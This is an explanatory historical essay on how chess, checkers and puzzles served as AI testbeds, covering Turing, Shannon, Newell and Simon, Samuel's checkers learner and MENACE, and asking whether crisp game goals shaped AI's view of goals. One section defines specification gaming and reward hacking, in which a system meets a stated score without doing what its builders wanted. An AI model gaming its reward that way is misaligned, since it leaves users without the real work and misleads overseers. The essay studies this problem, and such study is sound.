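# Chess, checkers and puzzles as AI testbeds, and the habit of crisply defined goals

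## Games, goals and scores: the terms of the question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of machines that do things for which people need intelligence. Since the late 1940s, researchers have tested many of their ideas on board games and puzzles, starting with chess and checkers (draughts in Britain). Backgammon, Go and video games followed, and today engineers train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Anyone who knows the rules of such a task can tell when someone has completed it, as when a chess player gives checkmate. Most of what people want from one another or from machines is less clearly defined. For example, no written rule settles whether a nurse has cared well for a patient or a teacher has taught a child well.

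Did decades of work on games lead AI researchers to expect that goals in general are easy to state? This historical question matters in practice because a system that skillfully pursues a badly stated goal can score very well and still not do what its builders wanted.

### A game as a formal problem

To give a game to a computer, a programmer needs to supply only a starting position, the moves permitted from each position, a test for whether the game is over, and an outcome for each way of ending. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) starts with an empty grid of nine squares, and each move puts the player's mark in an empty square. The game ends when one player has three marks in a line or when no square is empty, and the outcome is a win for one side or a draw.

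A puzzle has the same parts but only one player. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives mazes, Sudoku and the 15-puzzle as examples. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a frame until they are in order. The outcome is "solved" or "not solved", sometimes with a quantity to minimize, such as the number of moves.

In a two-player game, one player's gain is usually the other's loss. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the two players' results always add up to zero, and game theorists call the game zero-sum. Chess is zero-sum, and Lea's *Computer chess* puts it in the same formal class as Go, draughts and noughts and crosses, in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, and there are no dice.

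Any finite game of this kind can be played perfectly by a mechanical procedure called minimax. It involves listing every possible line of play to its end, recording each outcome, and then working backwards, assuming at each turn that the player to move takes the branch that is best for that player. This is easy for noughts and crosses, since two players can fill the grid in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. For chess, Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, assumes 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a typical game between masters. That gives 38⁸⁴ lines of play, a number with more than 130 digits, and no computer will ever work through them all.

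Winning at chess is a *crisply defined goal*, meaning that a mechanical test can determine whether a player has reached it. Such a goal can still be hard to reach. A beginner can recognize checkmate after one lesson but may never learn to force it against a good opponent. As contrasting examples, Plaat names preparing a meal, performing a dance and falling in love, activities whose goals and rules people mostly leave implicit.

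### Who has won, who is ahead, and what earns a reward

Writers on game-playing programs use "score" in several senses, which causes much confusion about goals. Noughts and crosses is a small enough game to show clearly how the senses differ.

The *win condition* is the rule that determines when a game is over and who has won. In tic-tac-toe, the grid has eight lines (three rows, three columns, two diagonals), and a program can check without any judgement whether one player has filled one of them.

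An *evaluation function* is a formula that estimates how good an unfinished position is. A simple one for noughts and crosses counts the lines still open to X, meaning those with no O in them, and subtracts the lines still open to O. If X begins in the centre and O replies in a corner, five lines remain open to X and four to O, giving a score of +1. If O replies in the middle of a side instead, the count is six against four, or +2. The higher score for X correctly indicates that the side square is the worse reply for O, since with good play it loses, while the corner draws.

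The formula can also be badly wrong. In one position, X holds the centre, the middle of the right-hand column and the middle of the bottom row, while O holds both top corners and moves next. Three lines are open to X and two to O, so the formula gives X a lead of one, but O wins immediately by completing the top row.

Chess programs need such estimates because they can almost never search to the end of the game. Ensmenger writes that a common method starts from the values chess teachers already used: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Programmers then add points for well-placed pieces. No such formula is uniquely right, and a program can play towards a position that looks strong but turns out to be lost one move beyond the limit of its search. In the rare positions where a program can search every line to the end of the game, it uses the actual result,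 a win, loss or draw, instead of an estimate.

*Reward* is the number that a learning system receives and is trained to make as large as possible over time. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning. An early example is MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player that Donald Michie, a British computer scientist with no computer available, built from about 304 matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for one layout of the grid and held coloured beads, with each colour standing for a move. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the matching box. After a win, according to the University of Göttingen, the operator added beads of the colours MENACE had played, and after a loss the operator took beads away, which made successful moves more likely in later games.

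A reward at the end of a game does not show which moves earned it. Michie (1963) reasoned that the reward's effect should weaken from the last move back to the first, since the last move probably contributed most to the result.

MENACE had no formula for judging unfinished positions and could not recognize three in a line. The operator applied the win condition and then converted the outcome into beads at a rate Michie had chosen. According to *Menace*, in the magazine Chalkdust, the machine received a reward for drawing as well as for winning, which is sensible because nobody can beat a perfect opponent at noughts and crosses. But the rules of the game do not set the number of beads for a draw. If an operator gave the same number for a draw as for a win, MENACE would drift towards safe draws as readily as towards wins, even though the win condition had not changed.

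A reward can also be used to improve an evaluation function, the separate formula a program uses to judge positions. In *Exercise 21.9* from AIMA-exercises, a collection of problems for AI students, the student adds a reward signal to a game such as tic-tac-toe, has two learning programs play each other, and uses the reward to adjust their evaluation function.

The win condition, the evaluation function and the reward also differ in how they can go wrong. The win condition cannot be mistaken, because it defines the game. A poor evaluation function can be detected because the program loses games. A poor reward is harder to detect because training measures success by that same reward, so someone has to look at the behaviour and notice that it is not what anyone wanted.

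### Testbeds, benchmarks and proxies

A *testbed* is a task researchers use to try out methods, hoping that what they learn applies to other tasks. A *benchmark* is a fixed task with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare systems. Chess has been both. Ensmenger reports that Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described it as a standardized "test-bed" for hypotheses. Chess also came with a ready-made scale, the Elo rating, which tournament officials compute from players' results against one another. Plaat puts a beginner at around 800, a middling player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. A program whose rating climbs from 1600 to 2400 has become better at beating chess players, but the rating doesn't measure whether its methods are useful for other problems, which a testbed is supposed to help researchers find out.

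Outside games, people who want a score usually have to settle for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what they want. Suppose a landlord wants a building in good repair and promises the caretaker a bonus if tenants send in fewer than five repair requests a month. The target looks reasonable, since tenants in a sound building have little to report. The caretaker could meet it by mending the boiler and the stairs, but could also meet it by locking away the request forms, which would bring the count to zero with nothing repaired.

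*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated goal without achieving what its author intended. This definition follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which defined the term for AI systems. There have been real cases in such systems since the early 1980s. When the stated goal is a reward, researchers often call this reward hacking.

Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a fault depends on what the task is for. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know how well a learning method maximizes a given reward can welcome an unforeseen loophole as a sign of the method's power, but someone who wants the job done cannot. They add that a stronger method may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the stated goal can matter more as the methods improve.

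The landlord's goal of "fewer than five requests" can be tested as mechanically as checkmate. The trouble was how the test related to what the landlord wanted. Checkmate is by definition a win, whereas the number of requests was only evidence about the state of the stairs, and it stopped being good evidence once the caretaker had a reason to tamper with it.

In chess, the score and the goal differ for anyone who cares about something beyond the game. A researcher who builds a chess program to understand intelligence, for example, uses victories as a proxy for understanding. Ensmenger describes the minimax chess program as a well-defined solution to the poorly defined problem of machine intelligence.

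### What the fruit fly promised

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and the comparison became common. It drew on the fly's great success in experimental biology. Fruit flies are cheap to keep and breed within about two weeks, so a geneticist can cross two strains and count the traits of the offspring much sooner than with cattle. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, traces the metaphor to Thomas Morgan, who won the Nobel Prize in 1933 for his work with the flies. Geneticists bred the variable wild insect into a standard laboratory animal and mapped its chromosomes.

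Relying on the fly for its convenience also narrowed research. Drawing on the historian Robert Kohler and others, Ensmenger notes that research on how parents pass traits to offspring flourished with the fly, while embryology, the study of how an organism develops, was neglected. Researchers also sidelined organisms less suited to laboratory life, such as the mould *Neurospora*.

Researchers who repeated the comparison between chess and the fruit fly seldom explained it. Plaat takes it to mean that chess would allow quick experiments, and that these would teach researchers about intelligence in general. There was never much doubt about the speed. Lessons from flies carry over because inheritance works largely the same way in other animals. For lessons from chess to carry over, playing well would have to use the same processes as thinking well about other things, which Plaat says researchers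 assumed.

Fruit flies were convenient for geneticists because they breed quickly, and geneticists did not assume that other animals, such as elephants, do too. Chess is similarly convenient for AI researchers because it has a crisply defined goal, but it would be a mistake to assume that medicine or housekeeping must have one. Whether AI researchers made that mistake has to be settled by evidence.

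### Three claims

The suspicion that games misled the field about goals bundles together three claims:

1. Researchers chose games because the goals of games were crisp.
2. That choice made them expect goals elsewhere to be easy to state.
3. Later benchmarks built around a reward inherited this habit and its faults.

To show that crisp goals explain the choice of games, a historian needs to know the reasons researchers gave at the time and the tasks they passed over. The early chess programmers cited clear rules and a clear objective. Ensmenger objects that checkers, Nim (a game of taking counters from heaps) and Go had these too. Chess also had prestige, a large literature, a standard notation, a rating system and a circuit of tournaments, and many of the programmers liked playing it. Crisp goals might well explain why researchers preferred games to translating Russian, but not why they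 preferred chess to checkers.

The claim about expectations is much harder to establish, because it concerns what researchers believed about tasks that were *not* games, and why they believed it. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that AI since its inception has designed systems to optimize a fixed, known objective, and that this becomes untenable in real applications because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. If he is right, AI researchers have a habit of working with fixed objectives, but the habit could have come from somewhere other than games. Economists maximize utility and control engineers minimize cost functions, though neither field developed through work on chess. Researchers can also work with a fixed goal without thinking real goals are like that, just as physicists can calculate with frictionless surfaces without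 believing in them. Better evidence would be a researcher who moved from games to a less clearly defined task, took the goal as given, and was surprised by the result.

To count as inherited from games, a habit must have come through people who worked on both, borrowed tasks, or a way of scoring that designers took from games. Resemblance is not enough. The imaginary landlord had no connection to computer chess, and the bonus failed as many rewards do, because anyone who pays for a proxy runs that risk. A preference for checkable goals can also be deliberate. Katz et al. (2026), writing about language models that make plans, concede that some tasks have no crisp states, actions or goals. They place such tasks outside standard planning "until formalized" and recommend finding a well-defined variant whose solutions can be checked.

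## 1945 to 1958: why the first researchers chose chess

The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote about machine chess before anyone had built a general-purpose computer that could store its own program. In a proposal for such a computer, finished at the end of 1945, he said it could fairly easily be made to play "a rather bad game". Ensmenger notes that much of Turing's later thinking about machine intelligence centered on an imagined chess player. Turing also wrote a chess program on paper, because no computer of the time could run it.

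### A brain without a body

Turing explained his interest in games most fully in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory. He first imagines building a whole artificial person, with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, and letting it roam the countryside to learn. He writes that this is probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but that it is too slow and impractical, and the creature would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. So he asks what a brain could do with almost no body, and suggests five fields: games (chess, noughts and crosses, bridge, poker), learning languages, translating them, cryptography, and mathematics.

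Turing compares games, cryptography, translation, mathematics and language learning partly by how little contact with the outside world each requires. Games and cryptography require the least, and translation and mathematics require more. A chess machine needs only a way to read the position on a special board and a way to announce its moves. Turing thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

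Turing objects to language learning because a computer has no eyes or legs, and his comparison does not consider how easy each goal is to state. His criterion still favours tasks with crisply defined goals, because if a machine can do a task without consulting the outside world, the task's own rules usually have to contain everything that affects success. Translation is an exception, since it needs only text, yet good translators disagree about which version is best.

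Turing didn't use checkmate to measure success either. The report ends with an experiment in which a poor chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or someone mechanically following Turing's written instructions, and the first player has to guess which. The instructions can do well in this test even if following them loses every game. Turing says he had tried something like this, and that the guess can be quite difficult.

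Turing developed the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. In a sample exchange, the questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess position with three pieces. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, gets the sum wrong by 100, and finds the rook move that gives mate. Unlike a sonnet, the sum and the chess move have answers that anyone can check with a pencil and a chessboard.

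At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing asks where researchers should begin. He notes that many people favour a very abstract activity such as chess. The alternative he describes is to give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English much as one teaches a child, a task that has no win condition. Turing did not know which approach was right and recommended trying both.

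### Shannon's reasons

The first published article on programming a computer to play chess came from a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calls the chess machine "an ideal one to start with" and gives four reasons:

1. The problem is "sharply defined", both in the permitted moves and in the ultimate goal, checkmate.
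2. It is neither trivial nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily.
3. People generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking. A machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by the word.
4. Chess is made up of separate squares, pieces and turns, which suits a digital computer.

A month earlier he had published a popular version, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), in Scientific American. In it he adds that games against human opponents would give a clear measure of the machine's ability. He also says that chess is unimportant in itself, and that the purpose is to develop techniques for more practical applications.

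The crisp goal comes first in both lists, so it clearly mattered to Shannon. But it was not enough, because he also discusses two tasks with equally crisp goals that were too easy. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a machine that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. An explicit set of rules covers that ending. The other task is Nim, which engineers had already built a machine to play perfectly. To find out who is winning, a player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play, and otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by first reducing the heap of 3 to 1.

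Unlike chess and checkers, Nim has a quick, exact test for every unfinished position. Of Shannon's four reasons, only the third, the game's reputation, favours chess over checkers.

Shannon also listed eight other kinds of machine that the work should lead to, all of which he believed possible in the immediate future. They would design electrical filters, design relay and switching circuits, route telephone calls according to circumstances, manipulate mathematical symbols, translate languages, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate a melody, and carry out logical deductions. He said such work differs from ordinary calculation because it deals with things other than numbers, calls for trial and error and "something of the nature of judgement", and has solutions that are "not merely right or wrong" but vary in quality. For example, a machine that designs good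 filters might be satisfactory even if the filters were not always the best possible.

Shannon says that solutions to these problems vary in quality just before he praises chess for its sharply defined goal, and he recommends chess as the place to start. This is strong evidence that he did not take checkmate as a model for goals in general.

Shannon does not say how anyone would measure quality in each of the eight cases. An engineer can measure which frequencies a filter lets through, but no comparable instrument exists for an orchestrated melody, and a military decision can be excellent by one standard and terrible by another. In the Scientific American article, Shannon sets a modest immediate goal for machine translation, a word-by-word version that conveys enough meaning to be understandable. That is a sensible aim, though someone still has to decide what counts as understandable. Shannon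 knew that these goals could be met to different degrees, and he seems to have assumed that programmers would have a suitable scale when they needed one.

### How checkmate drops out of the calculation

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon points out that nobody has a practical way to tell which. He assumes about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10¹²⁰ lines of play, far too many to search.

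So the program has to estimate. Shannon's evaluation function for a position P, from White's point of view, is:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's count minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 when White has one queen more than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled pawns, which stand one behind the other; backward pawns, which have fallen behind their neighbours; and isolated pawns, which have no neighbours to protect them. M is mobility, measured for instance by the number of legal moves. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and five fewer legal moves. The formula gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so White's advantage is worth a pawn and a half.

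Shannon offers the formula only as an illustration. He uses the familiar piece values and calls the weights 0.5 and 0.1 his own rough estimates. The rules behind the weights are generalizations from many games, and he warns that each probably has exceptions in particular positions.

The first term, ΔK, is zero in every legal position because the rules of chess never allow a king to be captured. Shannon explains that he included checkmate "artificially" by giving the king a value of 200, and that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. A side's other pieces add up to 39 at the start of the game and would total only 103 even if all eight pawns became queens, so a program that treats checkmate as the loss of a king will prefer mate to any amount of captured material. The formula thus represents checkmate, the goal that made chess "sharply defined", as a large number added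 to terms that are approximations.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener handled it similarly in a scheme published in 1948, which Newell and Simon (1964) quote in *An Example of Human Chess Play in the Light of Chess Playing*. Wiener's machine would give checkmating the opponent the highest valuation and being checkmated the lowest. His standard of success for everything short of mate was expert opinion, so captures, checks and other recognizable events would receive values close to those that good players would assign.

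To choose a move, Shannon combines the evaluation function f with minimax. In his example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program calculates f for nine positions. Black wants f to be low, so for each White move the program keeps only the lowest of the three values. These are +1, −7 and −6. White chooses the first move because its minimum is the highest. Even if another reply to the second move would leave White far ahead, White cannot count on it, because Black can choose the reply that brings f down to −7.

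In symbols, White chooses the move Mᵢ that maximizes the minimum, over Black's replies Mᵢⱼ, of f(MᵢⱼMᵢP), where MᵢⱼMᵢP is the position after both moves. To look further ahead, the program adds layers, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's. This differs from perfect play only in that the lines end in estimates.

Shannon estimates that looking ahead three moves by each side leads to about a billion positions. At a very optimistic one microsecond per position, the machine would take more than 16 minutes over each move, or ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. Unless there is a mate within those three moves, checkmate has no effect on what the program does. For most of the game it chooses moves that make f large, and f is what this report calls a proxy for the chance of winning.

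When mate is within range, the program plays for it. Shannon gives a position in which it would sacrifice a rook and then its queen to force mate on the third move, a kind of combination that amateurs often miss. In his words, it would play brilliantly within its limits.

### Correcting the proxy

Shannon saw that the evaluation function f could give a misleading score in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White's queen captures Black's queen and Black is about to recapture. If the calculation stops between the two captures, the formula puts White nine points ahead, although the exchange is even. Shannon proposed a second function, g(P), to test whether the position has settled. If a piece is under attack from a less valuable one, for example, the program searches further. It always searches at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

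A third function, h(P, M), determines whether a move M is worth exploring. It favours checks, captures and attacks, since these leave the opponent few replies. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and one of them considered only 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon wanted some of this selectivity, but he warned against screening out moves that look bad at first sight, because leaving a piece open to capture is sometimes the strongest move. He called the exhaustive method type A and the selective one type B. The exhaustive method eventually dominated computer chess.

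Each of these additions brings in more of the designer's judgement. Changing the weights also changes the machine's style, which the rules of chess don't determine. Shannon says the program will play positionally if it gives positional weaknesses a high value, and will play for combinations if it searches forcing moves more deeply.

Game results show whether a change to the evaluation function f was an improvement. If f overvalues knights, the program will lose games, and the losses will show that something is wrong. Shannon suggested that a higher-level program could vary the weights in f slightly and keep those that won the largest percentage of games. He thought the methods then available for this were not very practical, though the American engineer Arthur Samuel soon made something similar work for checkers. A program for orchestrating melodies might have an equally rough formula for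 a pleasing sound, but its programmers would have to rely on listeners' judgments to correct it, because there is no record of wins and losses.

This advantage of chess does not carry over well to the eight machines on Shannon's list. His method uses a formula to estimate quality and a definite result that can expose errors in the formula. A programmer can always write a formula for another task, but finding a definite result to check it against can be much harder.

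Chess players need to grade positions by degree only because they are fallible. Shannon imagines a game between two perfect players, Mr. A and Mr. B. They draw for colours and look at the board, and then one of them resigns or they agree to a draw. To them, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Ordinary players win easily when a queen ahead but with difficulty when a pawn ahead, so a continuous scale is useful to them, though the underlying goal is still exact. The quality of a melody is different, since unlimited computing power would not turn it into a win, a loss or a draw.

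### What Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted from chess

Allen Newell came to chess from the study of organizations. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, he had studied how crews handle information and make decisions. According to the encyclopedia article *Allen Newell*, the turning point was a seminar in September 1954, where the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described a working program that learned to recognize letters and other patterns. The talk convinced Newell that people could build intelligent, adaptive machines, and within months he had written a paper on chess.

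In that paper, *The Chess Machine* (1955), Newell valued chess for its complexity, which is nearly the opposite of Shannon's reason, that the game is sharply defined. Newell was interested in "ultracomplicated" problems, where the relevant information is inexhaustible, nobody can list the possible solutions or represent them simply, the solver cannot tell what processing is needed until other processing is done, and an acceptable answer is due within a limited time. He put most design problems in this class, along with translating languages and writing abstracts of scientific articles. Playing good chess belonged there too, and it made a convenient example because people already knew the game and what made it hard.

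Newell's paper is therefore evidence against a simple version of the story, that researchers chose chess because its goal was crisp. His four conditions cover information, possible solutions, processing and time, but leave out the possibility that people may be unable to say what they want. An abstract of a scientific article is hard to write partly because readers want different things from it, and a researcher who studies complexity through chess will not meet that difficulty.

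In 1958 Newell published *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. Their program divided the game into smaller goals, such as keeping the king safe, keeping the balance of material and controlling the centre. These goals came from chess teaching, as Shannon's weights had, and each had its own routines for proposing and judging moves. The program could stop at the first move that was good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon called this "satisficing". It suited people and machines that have too little time to compare every option, but it no longer even appeared to maximize the chance of checkmate.

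The three wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Ensmenger quotes the same words from Simon's writing of 1973, so the hope lasted. Much of that hope concerned psychology. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a biographical memoir, describes his work from the autumn of 1955 onward as a steady effort to understand the human mind by simulating it on a computer. The chess program was one of the first products, and Newell went on to study the limitations that kept such programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

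Several years later Newell and Simon concluded from chess programs that heuristic search, meaning search guided by rules of thumb about which possibilities to explore, could solve problems at a level "interesting by human standards". Separate parts of a program, such as the rules for proposing moves, held the knowledge specific to chess, and the overall scheme also worked for proving theorems. One program looked only for forced mates and began with the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. It found a mate eight moves deep after examining just 52 branches. In that narrow task, checkmate was the working goal and guided the search very effectively.

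Newell and Simon also compared the programs with people. Drawing on de Groot's studies and a recording of a player thinking aloud, they observed that human players stop from time to time to redefine the problem. A player might conclude, for instance, that White must now exploit a particular weakness, and then work on that. The players knew what counted as a win, but they still had to keep deciding what to aim for next. Newell and Simon found nothing like this process in the chess programs of the time.

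## 1949 to 1967: Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener

Arthur Samuel, an engineer who joined International Business Machines (IBM) in 1949, spent years of his spare time on a checkers program that improved the weights in its evaluation function, much as Shannon had suggested for chess. The first version, in 1952, played without learning. A version that learned followed in 1955 and appeared on television in February 1956. An encyclopedia entry, *Samuel's Checkers Player*, calls it the first machine learning system to receive public recognition.

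Samuel published unusually full details, including his failures, so readers can see which parts of the goal the program could work out and which he had to supply. In 1960 the program became the main example in an early public argument about machines that pursue badly stated goals.

### What Samuel wanted from a test problem

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel observes that a great deal of human work makes trivial demands on the intellect but does involve some learning. To have a computer do such work, programmers had to specify the method in exact detail, which was slow and expensive. He hoped that programs able to learn from experience would remove much of that labour. Games were a convenient place to start because they lack many of the complications of problems "taken from life", and he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left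 more room for studying learning. He gave five conditions that a suitable activity should meet:

1. Nobody knows a practical procedure that guarantees a win or a draw. Exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. At three choices per billionth of a second, that would take 10²¹ centuries.
2. "A definite goal" exists, along with at least one intermediate goal that bears on it. The programmer should know the sign of the intermediate goal, meaning whether more of it is good or bad.
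3. The rules are definite and known.
4. People already know enough about the activity to test the program's progress.
5. Many people are familiar with it and can follow what the program is doing. Human opponents also add "spice".

The definite goal in checkers is to leave the opponent unable to move. Samuel notes that most people think the goal is to capture all the opponent's pieces, because nearly every game ends that way. The intermediate goal is to have more pieces than the opponent.

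Samuel wrote that games satisfy the condition about rules, but many economically important problems do not. A program might learn the rules as it went along, but he thought that complication could wait. He attached no such caveat to the condition about goals, which might suggest that he expected economic problems to have clear goals. On the other hand, he would have had no reason to list a definite goal as a requirement if every problem had one.

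Samuel makes a bolder claim in the paper's abstract, that the principles "are, of course, applicable to many other situations". To apply them elsewhere, a programmer would need a definite goal and a way to measure progress toward it, such as the count of pieces in checkers. In a business or a hospital, finding the right measure can be the hardest part.

### From winning to counting pieces

To choose a move, the program looked ahead at least three half-moves (a half-move is one side's turn). If a capture was pending, it looked further, up to 20 half-moves. It then scored the resulting positions and worked backwards by minimax. Samuel usually allowed it about 30 seconds a move.

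The scoring formula, which he called a polynomial, was a weighted sum:

score = c × A + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

A is the piece advantage, in which a king counts for one and a half ordinary pieces, adjusted to favour exchanging pieces when ahead. Each t compares the two sides on another feature of the position. One term counts the squares a side can move to, and another counts the empty squares surrounded by three or more of a side's pieces. The weights w determine how much each feature matters and whether it is good or bad. Samuel supplied 38 of these terms. The formula used 16 at a time, and the program kept the other 22 in reserve.

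Samuel describes the formula as a series of substitutes. If the program could see far enough ahead, it would only need to check whether it was still in the game. Since it usually can't, it checks whether one side has gained pieces. Often no capture is in sight either, so it compares the two sides' positions. Ideally, a term with a small weight measures progress towards what a term with a larger weight measures.

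Unlike Shannon, Samuel left winning out of his scoring formula. His program tested for a win separately, because a win can occur only once in a game.

### Two kings against one

In Samuel's first learning method, which he called rote learning, the program stored the positions it met in play, along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If a later search of three half-moves ended at a stored position whose score came from looking three half-moves further, the program got the benefit of a search of six half-moves while computing only three. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played like a "better-than-average novice".

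This method worked badly in an ending that should have been easy. Two kings beat one king from almost any position, so once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every move it considered led to another winning position. All the moves therefore had the same score, and the program could not identify the one that made progress. It could move its kings around indefinitely without finishing the game.

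Samuel called the missing ingredient a "sense of direction". He supplied it by shrinking a score slightly for every half-move between the current position and the position where the score was calculated. Suppose a win is worth 100 and loses 1 for each half-move. A win three half-moves away is then worth 97 and a win seven half-moves away is worth 93, so the program takes the quicker one. The same rule makes it delay defeat, because a loss seven half-moves away scores −93, which is better than −97 for a loss three half-moves away. Several early attempts at learning had failed because Samuel had not properly accounted for the need for a sense of direction.

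The rules of checkers give no credit for winning quickly, but Samuel had to add a preference for quick wins to get his program to win. This was harmless because, once a win is certain in checkers, there is no harm in reaching it sooner. Penalizing surgeons for every minute of an operation would be much riskier, since rushing could harm patients.

### Alpha and Beta

The second method, which Samuel called learning by generalization, adjusted the weights in the scoring formula. He set up two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same formula throughout each game. Alpha also played against people.

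At each of its turns, Alpha scored the current position with the formula and saved the result. After both players had moved, it searched ahead from the new position and backed up a second score from later positions. Samuel called the second score minus the first "delta".

Suppose the formula gives a position +4, made up of +6 from mobility and −2 from a weakness. A move later, the search gives +9, so delta is +5. The formula's score was too low, which suggests that mobility deserved more weight and the weakness less. If the search had given −1, delta would have been −5, and the weights would have needed to change in the opposite direction.

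Alpha kept a running record of how well the sign of each term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from these correlations rather than changing them directly by the size of delta. After each move, Alpha gave a mark to the term with the weakest correlation. When a term had eight marks, Alpha moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

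Alpha used one score from its formula to correct another score from the same formula, which looks circular. Samuel acknowledged this but argued that the later score was more trustworthy, because the search that came before it found captures and exchanges the formula would miss, so the formula's roughness did less damage. If every position's score matched the score at the end of the most likely line of play, using the formula would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

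The later score could still be misleading, because an opponent's blunder made delta positive even if the original score was right. Bad play often led the early program to make wrong adjustments, so Samuel made it adjust less when delta was positive than when it was negative. He also reduced the rate at which new terms entered the formula to about one every 32 moves.

Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games, before these changes, and lost 12. During those games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some time. Fairly good amateurs who played it during this period called it "tricky but beatable". In the first 28 games after the changes, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier. Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of machine time were enough for the program to play better than he did. But after 28 games the generalizing version still could not win with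 two kings against one when the lone king had two squares to shelter in, in a corner.

### What the program could not learn

Alpha could change the weight of every term in the formula except the piece advantage, which Samuel computed separately and kept fixed. Samuel wrote that if a programmer reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning could only make it better at losing them.

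The weight adjustments would not correct a reversed sign, because they are calculated from scores that depend on it. With the sign reversed, the program's score would rise whenever it lost a piece. Delta would then be positive after moves that led to losses, and Alpha would give more weight to the features that preceded them. The learning procedure would work as designed, but the program would get better at losing.

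Alpha could correct the signs of terms other than piece advantage, and after 13 or 14 games of the second series it had identified many that started with the wrong sign. It used piece advantage as the standard for these corrections and had no standard for checking piece advantage itself. Samuel says that a programmer who did not know the right sign for piece advantage could find it by experiment, but would still have to fix it in the program because it is "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

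Samuel also had to supply the list of features. He had tried several abstract ways to score positions without using checkers players' ideas, but none worked. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported no progress in getting the program to invent its own features. Samuel had consulted some of the best players in the world, who were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words", or at least in words that he could turn into a program. Winning at checkers is easy to define, but these players could not explain how they knew they were getting closer to a win.

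### Learning without a reward for winning

Samuel's method was a forerunner of temporal-difference learning, which became one of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto (2018) point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, that unlike its successors, the method gave Alpha no reward for winning and did not treat the end of a game differently from any other position when adjusting the weights. Delta measures only whether the formula's evaluations are consistent from one move to the next, and even a useless formula can be perfectly consistent.

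Samuel had warned in a footnote that the program might keep only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. A formula that counts only squares would score every position 64. The search ahead would also return 64, so delta would always be zero and Alpha would have nothing to correct, even though the score gave it no basis for choosing between moves.

Samuel believed that the fixed piece-advantage term prevented this. Sutton and Barto reply that the term makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because Alpha could set the adjustable weights to cancel the fixed one. For example, if some combination of the other terms rose and fell exactly with the piece advantage, giving it an equal and opposite weight would leave a constant score. They connect this with Samuel's report that the program sometimes got worse with practice.

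Samuel did use wins and losses to decide which set of weights to keep, though Sutton and Barto are right that the weight adjustments used no reward for winning. At the end of each game between the two copies, a neutral part of the program determined which had done better. If Alpha had won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta had won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. If Alpha's formula had degenerated into a constant, Alpha would probably have lost to Beta often enough to trigger this reset.

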